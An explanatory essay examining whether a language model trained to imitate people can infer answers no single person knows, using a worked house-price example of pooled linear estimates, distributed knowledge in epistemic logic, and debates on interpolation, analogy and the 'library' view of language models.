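# Can a model that interpolates between human answers infer what no single person has inferred, and how would one test it?

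## What does it mean for a model to go beyond the people it imitates?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its developers feed it a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and adjust its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. Training scores the model on how well it predicts what somebody wrote, whether or not the writer was right. One would therefore expect the finished model to answer questions on far more subjects than any one writer could cover, but only with what some writer already knew.

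Tom Cunningham is an economist who worked at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI before he joined METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). His *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives five reasons why a model that imitates people could outperform them. One is interpolation, which means estimating the answer to a new question from the answers to related questions. Cunningham writes that interpolating between different people's answers "can be functionally equivalent to inference", and that the model will therefore sometimes reliably answer questions that no human can.

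Cunningham admits that he has "not yet come up with a crisp question" that a model can answer accurately and no human can. He instead notes that models write Shakespearean sonnets about particular television episodes, which arguably no human can do. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, also did fairly well in Catalan although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text, and he takes this to imply that it could answer questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. Neither example settles much, because a sonnet has no correct answer to check, and people who don't speak Catalan know the answers that GPT-3 gives in it. Translation between two languages that no one person speaks would be a better example, but his post is inconsistent about it. He first writes that he knows of no explicit confirmation that models can do this, and later cites it as something they visibly do.

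Part of the difficulty is measurement, because many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, as Cunningham points out. A model that gave a correct answer the labellers had missed would therefore be marked wrong.

### Imitation and checked answers

Imitation training means training a model to predict text or answers that people produced, with no separate check on whether they are true. It can continue after the first pass over web text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, starts from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to copy good responses to instructions. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, but of a narrower group, the raters companies pay to write the responses. Preference tuning shows the model pairs of its own answers and which of the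 two people preferred. Human judgment is still the standard, but people now rate answers instead of writing them.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't require anyone to have written down a successful solution. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome (such as whether the number matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Cunningham makes the same distinction when he argues that chess and Go programs that became superhuman by playing against themselves were not imitating anyone, because they could observe directly whether they had won.

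Current models mix imitation with training on checked answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole sequence for a family of models whose data and recipes are public. The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in its first version and from about 2 trillion more of text, images and audio in its second. Supervised fine-tuning followed, with about 3.7 million text examples alongside images and speech. The model then went through reinforcement learning on a pool of 349,300 prompts, with rewards that came from checking or running its output. This last stage alone raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 38.0% to 45.8%. The supervised stage had also combined imitation with checks for correctness. Other models wrote some of the worked solutions, and where a test version of the smaller model had failed a problem in all eight attempts,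 the developers supplied a solution they had verified.

So when a present-day model solves something new, its success does not show what imitation alone could have done. Cunningham's later paper, *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), argues that models with human judgment as their ground truth answer questions up to the limits of human expertise "but rarely beyond", while models that learn against the real world can extend what people know. He adds that the second kind of training had become much more popular over the preceding 18 months. The most striking evidence comes from the same period. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes of slope in public discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point, and finds a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities and a milder one for mathematical results. Whatever share of this is due to AI, it is poor evidence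 about imitation, because training against the real world had already become much more popular.

If reinforcement only brings out what imitation had already put into the network, its successes would count as successes of imitation. Some experiments point that way. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a small pretrained model and to a copy that had been further trained with reinforcement. Reinforcement raised the share of correct single attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the pretrained model write the answers, substituting the other model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the pretrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

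Researchers disagree about whether that generalizes. In its review of earlier work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes standard reinforcement learning as often improving a model's first try without enabling it to solve problems that the original model couldn't solve in many tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model builds new chains of reasoning by practising sub-tasks it can already solve.

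Even if the first view is right, the reply is inadequate, because Cunningham's claim is about answering reliably. Suppose a pretrained model produces the right answer to an open question once in 256 attempts. The model is then in some sense capable of answering the question, but neither it nor its user can identify the right attempt without a checker, which imitation training does not provide.

### Five routes past human performance

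The first of Cunningham's five routes is noise. People answer the same question differently, and a model that consistently gives the average answer errs less than people do on average. The second is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist about water and like an entomologist about bugs. The third is interpolation. The fourth is priors, the assumptions a learner uses to fill gaps in its data. A model with better priors could find, for example, cycles in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. The fifth is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but cannot state. A model could absorb this knowledge from enough of those judgments and then use it in ways those people cannot.

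Of the ways a model might go beyond the people it imitates, only interpolation could let it infer, from several people's answers, something none of them has inferred. Averaging away noise requires that people have already answered the same question. Specialization picks the right person's answer without adding to it. With better priors, the improvement comes from the machine's own assumptions, and one person's records might have been enough to produce it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge somebody already had. These routes can work together, and in a real model it may be hard to tell which produced a given answer, which is one reason a clean test is difficult to build.

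### Four standards of "superhuman"

Cunningham writes four possible meanings of "better than humans" as inequalities. Let *a* be the true answer to a question, *c* the model's answer and *hᵢ* the answer of person *i* out of *m* people, and let E be the average over some set of questions. All four inequalities require the model's error, E[(*a* − *c*)²], to be no larger than the human error, but they define human error differently.

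| Standard | Human error to match or beat | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | (1/*m*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | the average person's error |
| Medium | E[(*a* − (1/*m*) Σᵢ *hᵢ*)²] | the error of the averaged answer |
| Strong | minᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | the error of the best person overall |
| Super-strong | E[minᵢ (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | the error of the best person on each question |

The last row corrects a slip in Cunningham's post, which has E[(minᵢ {*a* − *hᵢ*})²] and so takes the minimum before squaring. If the truth is 100 and two people answer 101 and 150, the differences are −1 and −50. The minimum is −50, which gives 2,500, the squared error of the worse answer. The minimum should be taken after squaring, which gives 1, the squared error of the better answer.

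A small example shows how much the standards differ. A hydrologist and an entomologist each answer exactly right in their own field and 10 units too high in the other's, and half the questions come from each field. The average person's squared error is 50. The averaged answer is always 5 too high, so its squared error is 25. The best person overall scores 50, since the two are equally good, and the best person on each question scores 0. Averaging beats the best individual here, but it would lose if one person were an expert and the other a fool. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order. A model that always sides with the right specialist also scores 0. It beats the first three standards and ties the fourth, which counts as passing because the inequality allows ties. To go beyond both people, it would need a smaller error than either on some question that both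 get wrong.

Cunningham concludes that noise and specialization are enough for the first three standards, and that the super-strong one requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This is nearly right, but noise reduction alone can occasionally meet the super-strong standard. If two people always err by the same amount in opposite directions, their average is always correct. Experiments on transcendence, in which a model scores higher on a test than every expert whose data trained it, concern the strong standard. A model can do that without correctly answering any question that all the experts would miss.

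One problem with the super-strong standard is that it rewards luck. If twenty people who know nothing about a yes-or-no question each guess, the chance that all twenty are wrong is about one in a million. The best person's error is therefore practically zero on every such question, and no model could do better, even though none of the twenty knows the answer. The comparison should depend on whether anyone can answer from what they know.

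### Three kinds of question

With that condition in place, questions fall into three kinds. The union of individual knowledge contains every question that at least one person can answer from what they know, such as what the capital of Switzerland is, or something only one archivist remembers. A pooled question is one whose answer follows from what several people know together, though none of them knows enough to answer it alone. If one villager knows that the well dates from the year the bridge opened, another knows that the bridge opened in 1911, and they have never spoken, then the age of the well is a pooled question. The third kind of question needs a new observation. For example, this morning's water level in the well doesn't follow from anything anyone has recorded.

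Cunningham remarks in his 2023 post that the questions a model can answer will not in general be a subset of those its contributors could answer. Any surplus has to come largely from pooled questions. His later notes are less definite about how large it is. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) treats a chatbot as essentially a database of questions with public answers, but allows that it can also answer a question nobody has answered if the answers to other questions predict it. He also supposes there that models have seen more data than people but extrapolate from it less well, which would favour questions that lie between known answers over those that lie outside them.

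By 2026 he draws a knowledge-sharing model that adds nothing to the combined knowledge of individuals. His diagram plots the effort that a range of tasks takes three people and places the model exactly at the lowest of the three for each task. In the same post, though, he splits factual problems into finding the relevant documented facts and inferring the answer from them, with a ceiling that only new facts can raise. Below that ceiling, the inferring step could still answer questions that require combining facts known to different people. The diagram does not allow for this, and he does not reconcile the two.

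### Three senses of "no single human"

"No human can answer this" is just as loose. It may mean only that no one has answered the question, which is a very low bar. Almost certainly no one has ever written down the product of two random twelve-digit numbers, though anyone who can multiply could work it out on paper. Many unproved theorems also belong here. They may follow from axioms that every mathematician knows, but no one has done the work of deriving them.

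Going beyond the people it imitates may mean that a model answers a question none of them could answer from what they know. The two villagers are in this position, and a pooled question is beyond every single person in this sense.

Or it may mean that no one could answer even with the whole public record and time to study it. The question about the well doesn't qualify in this sense if both villagers' diaries are in a library, because a patient reader could use them to date the well in an afternoon. Nor does any other question that can be answered by combining parts of the record, unless combining them takes more reading or calculation than one person could do in a lifetime. Most of the remaining questions need a new observation, which interpolation between old answers can't supply.

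Cunningham moves between these senses. In the 2023 summary he writes of questions "that no human can answer", which sounds like the third sense. But his examples in the same post fit the second, since they are things that probably no human can do "without help", and in the 2025 note he uses the first, questions nobody has answered before. The claim is interesting, and has a chance of being true, in the second sense. The one fully specified question in the 2023 post also fits that sense. It is an artificial question with two people, three unknown quantities and a little linear algebra.

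## How can pooled answers settle a question that none of their authors can?

Anyone can check Cunningham's artificial question by hand. It proves that two people's answers can together settle something that neither person could settle alone. Changing its details one at a time shows how many conditions this result depends on.

### Questions as lists of attributes

Cunningham represents a question as a vector, *q*, which lists the question's attributes, each either +1 or −1. The attributes' weights form a second vector, *w*, which describes the world and which nobody observes directly. To get the answer, *a* = *q*·*w*, you multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results.

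In this example, which is not Cunningham's, every question is about how far a house's price is above or below the local average, in units of £10,000. The three attributes are having a garden, having a garage and being on a main road, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The true weights are (3, 1, −2), so gardens and garages raise the price and main roads lower it. A house with all three is worth 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 units above the average.

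People learn the weights by seeing what some houses sell for. Stack the questions a person has seen as the rows of a matrix *Q*, and put their answers in a column *a*. A person who has seen fewer houses than there are attributes can't pin down all the weights, and the best estimate is

ŵ = *Q*′(*QQ*′)⁻¹*a*.

*Q*′ is *Q* with its rows and columns swapped. *QQ*′ is a small table of how much each pair of questions overlaps, and its inverse, (*QQ*′)⁻¹, stops the overlap from counting twice. Multiplying by *Q*′ then gives one estimate per attribute. Many sets of weights fit the observed answers exactly, and the formula picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. That choice is right if, before seeing any prices, one assumes that each weight is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ².

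The language model in this set-up uses the same formula, but its *Q* and *a* contain only what people wrote down. If a single author records everything she has observed, the model reaches her estimates and answers every question as she would. If she leaves things out, it generally does worse than she does. Any gain therefore has to come from having more than one author.

### Two people and a house neither can price

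Person A has seen the houses (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with prices 2 and 0. These differ only in the garage, so A can work out that the garage's weight is half the difference in price, or 1. But both houses have a garden and stand on a main road, so A knows only that those two weights add up to 1. The formula splits the 1 equally between them, so A's estimate is (0.5, 1, 0.5).

Person B has seen houses (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), with prices 2 and 6. The houses differ only in the road, so B can work out that the road's weight is exactly −2 and that the garden and garage weights add up to 4. B's estimate is (2, 2, −2).

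A third kind of house, (1, −1, −1), comes up for sale. It has a garden, no garage and a quiet street. A guesses 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1. B guesses 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The true answer is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4.

A model that has read both records can answer the new question correctly. The house both people saw is priced at 2. A's record shows that removing the garage lowers the price by 2, and B's shows that moving to a quiet street raises it by 4, so making both changes gives 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. In vectors, the new question is (1, −1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) − (1, 1, 1), so its answer is 0 + 6 − 2 = 4. (The minus sign before the third term matters for whether this is interpolation in the strict geometric sense.) Cunningham explains the result by noting that the model can infer the second and third weights. It also needs the first, which it gets from the shared house as 2 − 1 + 2 = 3.

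Three attributes give only eight possible questions. A and B can each answer four, with two in common, so they cover six between them. The other two are the pooled questions, which neither can answer alone: the house above and its opposite, a house on a main road with a garage and no garden.

### How large the errors are

In his 2025 note, Cunningham derives the expected squared error on a new question:

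σ²‖(*I* − *P*)*q*‖², where *P* = *Q*′(*QQ*′)⁻¹*Q*.

*P* picks out the part of *q* that you can build by adding and subtracting multiples of the questions already seen. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so (*I* − *P*)*q* is the part you cannot build. The double bars stand for length, so the error is the prior variance times the squared length of the part you cannot build.

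For A, the familiar part of (1, −1, −1) is (0, −1, 0) and the unfamiliar part is (1, 0, −1), whose squared length is 2. For B the unfamiliar part is (1, −1, 0), again with squared length 2. If you average the two guesses, you average the unfamiliar parts too, which gives (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a squared length of 1.5. With both records together nothing is unfamiliar. (The formula needs one small repair here, because the shared house would appear twice in the pooled *Q* and *QQ*′ would then have no inverse. Dropping the duplicate fixes it.)

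| Source of the answer | Answer (truth: 4) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −1 | 2σ² |
| B alone | 2 | 2σ² |
| Average of the two guesses | 0.5 | 1.5σ² |
| Best possible use of the two guesses | 1 | σ² |
| Pooled records | 4 | 0 |

The last column averages over all the worlds that the prior allows. In this world, A happens to miss by 5 and B by 2.

The wisdom of crowds does not explain the gain. Averaging helps a little, but 4 lies outside the range from −1 to 2, so no weighted average of the guesses could reach it. A cleverer rule for combining them would not reach it either. A's guess equals minus the garage's weight, and B's equals minus the road's weight, because the terms they cannot separate cancel out. Someone who knew how both had arrived at their guesses could recover those two weights but would learn nothing about the garden. Their best estimate would be the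 sum of the guesses, 1.

B is in a better position than this outsider. Cunningham derives a formula for how one person should update on hearing another's estimate. B knows which houses A has seen, so B expects A to guess −2, but hears −1. By the formula, B should move by twice the surprise, from 2 to 4, which is the correct value. B needs only A's guess to get there, even though that guess is mistaken. "No human can answer" is therefore true of this house only while A and B don't talk, which is a much weaker claim than Cunningham's summary suggests.

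*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines substitutes and complements for pieces of information much as economists do for goods. A piece of information adds less if you already have a substitute for it, and more if you already have a complement. Before anyone has seen a price, the expected error on the new house is 3σ². A's record reduces that error by σ² on its own, but by 2σ² for someone who already has B's record. The two records are therefore complements, whereas independent noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as those from an ordinary crowd, are typically substitutes.

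In the extreme case, each piece of information is worthless alone. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two experts each see one random bit, and the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each expert's best estimate is one half whichever bit they see, so anyone who hears only the estimates learns nothing, even though the two bits together determine the answer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same example but reports no explicit sign of such complementary information in the human–AI decision tasks it surveyed, which included spotting deepfakes. The set of tasks is narrow, but the result is a reason not to assume that pooled questions are common.

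### When pooling fails

So far A and B have written only about houses they have seen. Suppose they instead answer every possible question, guessing where they have to. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the mean of their two sets of weights, though he still needs to confirm the equal weighting. The conjecture holds exactly for ordinary least squares if both answer every question equally often, while a learner that allows for noise would shrink the result slightly towards zero. Here the mean is (1.25, 1.5, −0.75), which gives 0.5 for the new house. This is the same as averaging the two guesses, with the same expected error of 1.5σ². The model also becomes less accurate on houses that A or B has seen. A's second house sold for the average price, but the model now puts it at −1, because B's guess of −2 counts as much as A's observation. The model's expected error on that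 house is 0.5σ², while A's was zero.

Cunningham concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. This condition need not hold as strictly as his all-or-nothing case implies, because a little uninformed writing adds little error. Suppose nobody writes about the new house, a share *f* of the recorded answers about A's second house are B's guesses, and the same share of those about B's second house are A's guesses. The expected error on the new house is then 6*f*²σ². With *f* at one half this is 1.5σ² again, but with *f* at one tenth it is 0.06σ², and the model answers 3.3.

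Omissions from the record can do as much damage as guesses. If neither person records the house they have both seen, the pooled record contains only (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The model then answers 3, with an expected error of 2σ². That is no better than A or B alone, who both remember the shared house. This is a problem because people are plausibly least likely to write down what everybody knows.

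Pooling also works only if the questions have something in common. Cunningham's 2025 note includes a simpler model of "atomic" questions, in which the answer to one carries no information about any other. Knowing the capitals of Switzerland and France doesn't help with the capital of Mongolia. A new question of this sort is unfamiliar to everyone, and combining records yields only the union of what each person knows.

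Even when questions share attributes, there may be far too many attributes for the recorded questions to cover. Cunningham shows that the expected error, averaged over all possible questions, is σ²(*p* − *r*), where *p* is the number of attributes and *r* is the number of independent questions in the record. With 1,000 attributes, someone who has seen no questions has an average error of 1,000σ². If two people have each seen 100 questions, and all 200 are independent, each person has an average error of 900σ² and the pooled record has 800σ². The model therefore beats both people on average, but its error is only about 11% lower than theirs. Cunningham claimed that a model could answer *reliably*, but without further luck this holds only for questions that are exact combinations of recorded ones.

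Noise is less destructive, but it accumulates. If each recorded price has an independent error with variance *s*², the sum 0 + 6 − 2 includes the errors of all its terms. The shared house appears in both records, so averaging halves its variance, and the total comes to 2.5*s*². The pooled answer is therefore less reliable than any of the recorded answers behind it. Many independent records of each house would average these errors out, but would not remove a mistake that everyone makes.

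Pooling fails most seriously when the world isn't linear. Suppose a garage is valuable on a main road, where there is nowhere else to park, and a nuisance on a quiet street, where it only takes up garden. Let the price be +1 for a garage on a main road or no garage on a quiet street, and −1 otherwise. A and B have then each seen prices of 1 and −1. The sum that worked before gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for the new house, whose true price is 1. A and B would each have guessed −1, so pooling doubles the error from 2 to 4.

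Cunningham mentions an extension that would allow for such interactions by letting attributes act in pairs, but doesn't know whether it has a neat solution. In this small case it does. Suppose we add a fourth attribute, the product of garage and road, and give its weight the same prior variance as the others. The recorded houses become (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and the new one (1, −1, −1, 1). The new vector is at right angles to all three, so the best estimate is zero for A, for B and for anyone with both records, even with the original prices of 2, 0 and 6. The records settle the question only for a learner who already assumes that attributes simply add up, and nothing in either record can test that assumption.

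### Distributed knowledge

Logicians have a general account of pooled knowledge that doesn't depend on weights or sums. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes a person's knowledge in terms of the possible worlds their information leaves open. The person knows a fact if it is true in all of those worlds. A group's combined information rules out every world that at least one member can rule out, and whatever is true in all the remaining worlds is the group's *distributed knowledge*. In the book's example, Alice knows only that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, while Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but together they have distributed knowledge that it is Susan.

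In the house example, a world is a set of three weights. A's prices leave open every world in which the garage's weight is 1 and the other two add up to 1. These worlds form a straight line in three-dimensional space, and the price of the new house takes every possible value along it. B's prices leave open a different line. The two lines cross at one point, (3, 1, −2), where the price of the new house is 4. In general, pooled answers can settle a question even if they leave open more than one world, as long as the answer is the same in all of them.

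A pooled question is one whose answer is distributed knowledge in a group but not known to any member. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) describes this as hypothetical knowledge, which the members could reach by combining what they know, whether or not they have done so. The paper compares twelve definitions and shows that what counts as distributed knowledge depends on how the members combine what they know. The most common approach, striking out worlds, lets members share information by any means, even by merging their brains or databases. A stricter approach counts only what follows from statements that members know and can express in the formal language. Everything that is distributed knowledge on the strict definition is also distributed knowledge on the common one, but not the other way round.

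The strict definition fits a language model better, but even that assumes more than the model has. The model gets only sentences that somebody actually wrote, and some of them may be false. Written records can therefore contradict one another, whereas things people really know cannot, because knowledge is true by definition. If A had noted the shared house at 2 and B had noted it at 3, striking out the worlds that conflict with either record would leave none. A learner then has to decide how far to trust each source, which the logic of distributed knowledge doesn't cover.

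### What a trained network may lack

Distributed knowledge includes everything that follows from the record, but a learner may infer much less. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes reasoners who are "logically omniscient", meaning that they work out every consequence of their information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls this excessive idealization the principal complaint against the approach. Someone can know the axioms of a theory without knowing every theorem that follows from them. Cunningham's model makes the same assumption implicitly, because applying ŵ = *Q*′(*QQ*′)⁻¹*a* draws every conclusion that the answers and the prior support. Training isn't guaranteed to lead a network to all of those conclusions, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks combine facts from separate documents.

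The formula also starts from questions that someone has already coded into the right attributes. A network is given sentences, and has to learn that one seller's "lock-up" is another's "garage" and that the colour of the front door doesn't matter. Cunningham concedes that his simple pictures make a small sample look sufficient, when real questions have a great many dimensions and most network designs generalize poorly. He regards the success of transformers, the design behind current language models, as a remarkable exception.

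Getting the attributes right may still not be enough. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses kernel models, which predict a new case from its similarity to the training cases. When such a model represents its inputs as combinations of parts, it can only add up values for the parts and combinations that appeared in training. It can therefore predict the additive house prices but not the ones that depend on parking, which require a value for a combination absent from training. The paper also identifies two ways a model can fail even on purely additive tasks. In a "memorization leak", what the model learns attaches partly to particular training examples rather than to their parts. In "shortcut bias", the model relies on accidental regularities in the training set. Tests on several kinds of deep network agreed with the theory for additive tasks.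 A network could therefore misprice the house even if it had both records, the world really were linear and the attributes were cleanly separated.

The linear model also leaves out a conflict between predicting people and being right. Its computer learns to predict human answers, and it gets the new house right only because neither A nor B ever wrote about it. If asked, they would have said −1 and 2, so a perfect predictor of their answers would give one of those instead of the correct answer, 4.

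## Is such an answer an inference or only a recombination?

The step that prices the new house, which Cunningham counts as interpolation, is not interpolation in the strict geometric sense. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction at a point inside the convex hull of the data, and counts everything else as extrapolation. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

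Every house in the example is a corner of a cube, because each of its three attributes is +1 or −1. A corner of a cube is never in the hull of other corners. For example, a weighted average of houses equals the new house, (1, −1, −1), only if every house in the average has a garden, lacks a garage and stands on a quiet street, and only the new house fits that description. The same argument works for any number of attributes, so with yes-or-no attributes no new question is a case of interpolation in the strict sense.

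Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the points outside the hull into two groups. Extrapolation covers those you can still reach with weights that add up to 1, if you allow negative weights. Hyperpolation covers the rest. If all the data lie on a line drawn across a sheet of paper, interpolation covers the line between the data points, extrapolation covers the line beyond them, and hyperpolation covers the rest of the sheet.

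With both records, the new house is an extrapolation, because it equals one recorded house plus another minus the third. With either record alone, it is a hyperpolation. A's two houses both stand on a main road, so the line through them never reaches a quiet street, and B's both have a garage, so the line through them never reaches a house without one.

Data can also settle a hyperpolation if the model assumes enough. The other pooled question was about a house on a main road with a garage and no garden, (−1, 1, 1). All the recorded houses have gardens, so this one is a hyperpolation even for someone with both records. The linear model still prices it correctly, at 2 − 0 − 6 = −4, because it assumes that reversing every attribute reverses the sign of the price. If you add an unknown constant to every price, the records still fix the first pooled answer but no longer fix this one.

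Ord accepts that infinitely many functions fit the data and differ elsewhere, so any generalization needs an assumption such as simplicity. His example is the curve cos √(*x*² + 400). Replacing the unexplained 400 with *y*² gives cos √(*x*² + *y*²), a pattern of circular ripples that contains the original curve as one slice. The whole pattern is simpler than the slice, which is a reason to believe in the pattern. In 2024, Ord also suggested that AI systems lacked creativity because they hyperpolated badly, and pointed to their apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science. AI systems have since produced such results.

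Strict interpolation is rare outside toy examples too. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points scattered evenly in a ball, the number of data points needed to enclose a new one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions the formula gives roughly 11 trillion points. They also tested ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a trained network's 512-dimensional internal description of each picture. With 10 randomly chosen dimensions, 90% of the test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

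Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks extrapolate nearly all the time, often very well, and that the hull is therefore a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than data points. A later paper on image classification, *Over-parameterization* (2022), adds that the extrapolation is "significant yet limited", which suggests that a point's distance from the data matters more than whether it falls inside the hull. Cunningham's claim therefore makes sense only if "interpolation" has its broader, non-geometric meaning.

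### Stored programs and analogies

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, applies the idea of interpolation to programs instead of answers. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he describes a language model as a "continuous, interpolative kind of database" that contains millions of small programs, such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. In this account, a prompt retrieves a program and supplies its input. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes models as helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data.

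Part of this is out of date. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet called language models a "big interpolative memory" and presented ARC, a set of puzzles he designed, as a kind of IQ test that resists memorization. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. This doesn't show he was wrong about imitation, because current models also train on answers checked for correctness.

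But even a database of stored programs could answer pooled questions. Suppose a model has a program that takes "X dates from the same year as Y" and "Y dates from 1911" and returns 1911 for X. If the model runs this stored program on what the two villagers wrote, it gets a date for the well, which nobody had worked out before.

Much then depends on how general the stored programs are. In the textbook's example, models of the time added numbers correctly only about 70% of the time and did better with more common digits, whereas someone who has learned to carry the one can use the same method for any digits.

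Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, found a similar dependence on familiar cases in GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public. They generated 200 nonsense adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and tested whether GPT-J preferred *-ity* or *-ness* to turn each into a noun. Neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns occurred in the training text. They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two kinds of simpler program fitted to the same text, one that applies rules and another that chooses based on similarity to stored words.

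For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, all the programs made the same predictions, so these words couldn't show whether GPT-J was using rules or analogy. For the less regular *-ous*, the best analogy program matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule program 65.7%. For *-ive* the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Word frequency gave stronger evidence for analogy. GPT-J's confidence was higher for nouns common in its training text than for rare ones, even with the most regular endings, whereas a rule would apply equally to common and rare words. Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose, and GPT-4, a newer model, matched their choices on the irregular endings less often than GPT-J did.

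Both models are now old, and choosing a suffix is a poor test of inference because it has no premises and often no right answer. Reasoning by analogy can also still be inference. The pooled price completes an analogy. On a main road, the house with a garage costs 2 and the one without costs 0, so if the house with a garage on a quiet street costs 6, the one without should cost 4. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to the price, this analogy is also a valid calculation.

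### The same answers by another process

Cunningham writes that interpolation can be "functionally equivalent to inference". Two processes are functionally equivalent if they give the same answers, however differently they work. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that this isn't enough for intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block concludes that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

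The equivalent for houses is a printed list of all eight prices. Reading the new house's price, 4, off the list is not an inference, but somebody had to put it there. Block's programmers could write their conversations because they already knew how to converse, whereas neither A nor B knows the price of the new house. If a network that learned only from their two records reliably gets such prices right, something has combined the records, either during training or when the question arrived. If it happened during training, the model may well be looking the answer up, but the inference has still taken place.

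A list also quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 10³⁰ possible houses but only 100 weights. No network could store that many prices separately, so a network that priced randomly chosen houses correctly would need something much more compact, such as the weights.

Block's argument does show that "the same answers" is ambiguous. The list and the calculation agree on all eight houses given the current records. If A's second house had sold for 1 instead of 0, the calculation would give 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 for the new house, but the old list would still give 4. A way of producing answers is equivalent to inference in a useful sense only if it would also agree with inference for other possible records.

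### Libraries and librarians

A related view compares language models to libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors call these models a "cultural technology" that, like the printing press, passes on what people already know. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a version they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models transmit existing content without creating new content and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

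Models write sentences nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still borrow its meaning, much as a photocopy does. They imagine a program that swaps names at random and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is new and false, but it has meaning because people supplied the words and the program reliably preserves the original grammar. Language models similarly produce intelligible text because they learned from it, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

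Names that a model invents are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody in the training data had used it for him. Defenders could say that it refers to him because of somebody else's intentions, perhaps those of the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt.

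Lederman and Mahowald think the defenders' best option is to appeal to the reader, but that this would count too many things as meaningful. Suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and gave it only on nights before wet days. A listener could learn tomorrow's weather from the croak, but the croak wouldn't be an English word. The puzzle disappears if models do have beliefs and intentions. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind, models have them if assuming so explains their behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald don't insist on this theory or claim that models are intelligent or conscious.

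Pooled questions challenge the library view more directly than invented names do. The sentence "The well dates from 1911" contains no new word, and all its meaning could come from the villagers' diaries, but neither diary contains that claim. A model could therefore borrow all of its meanings and still produce information that none of the writers it borrowed from had. Anyone who maintains that the model only transmits what already existed would have to say that everything that follows from the diaries was already in them.

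### Does deduction only rearrange its premises?

Philosophers have long worried about whether deduction can produce anything new. One common way to measure information is by the possibilities it rules out. In a valid deduction, the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true, so it rules out no possibility that the premises left open. By this measure, no valid deduction adds information to its premises, and that includes every mathematical proof. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in the 1970s.

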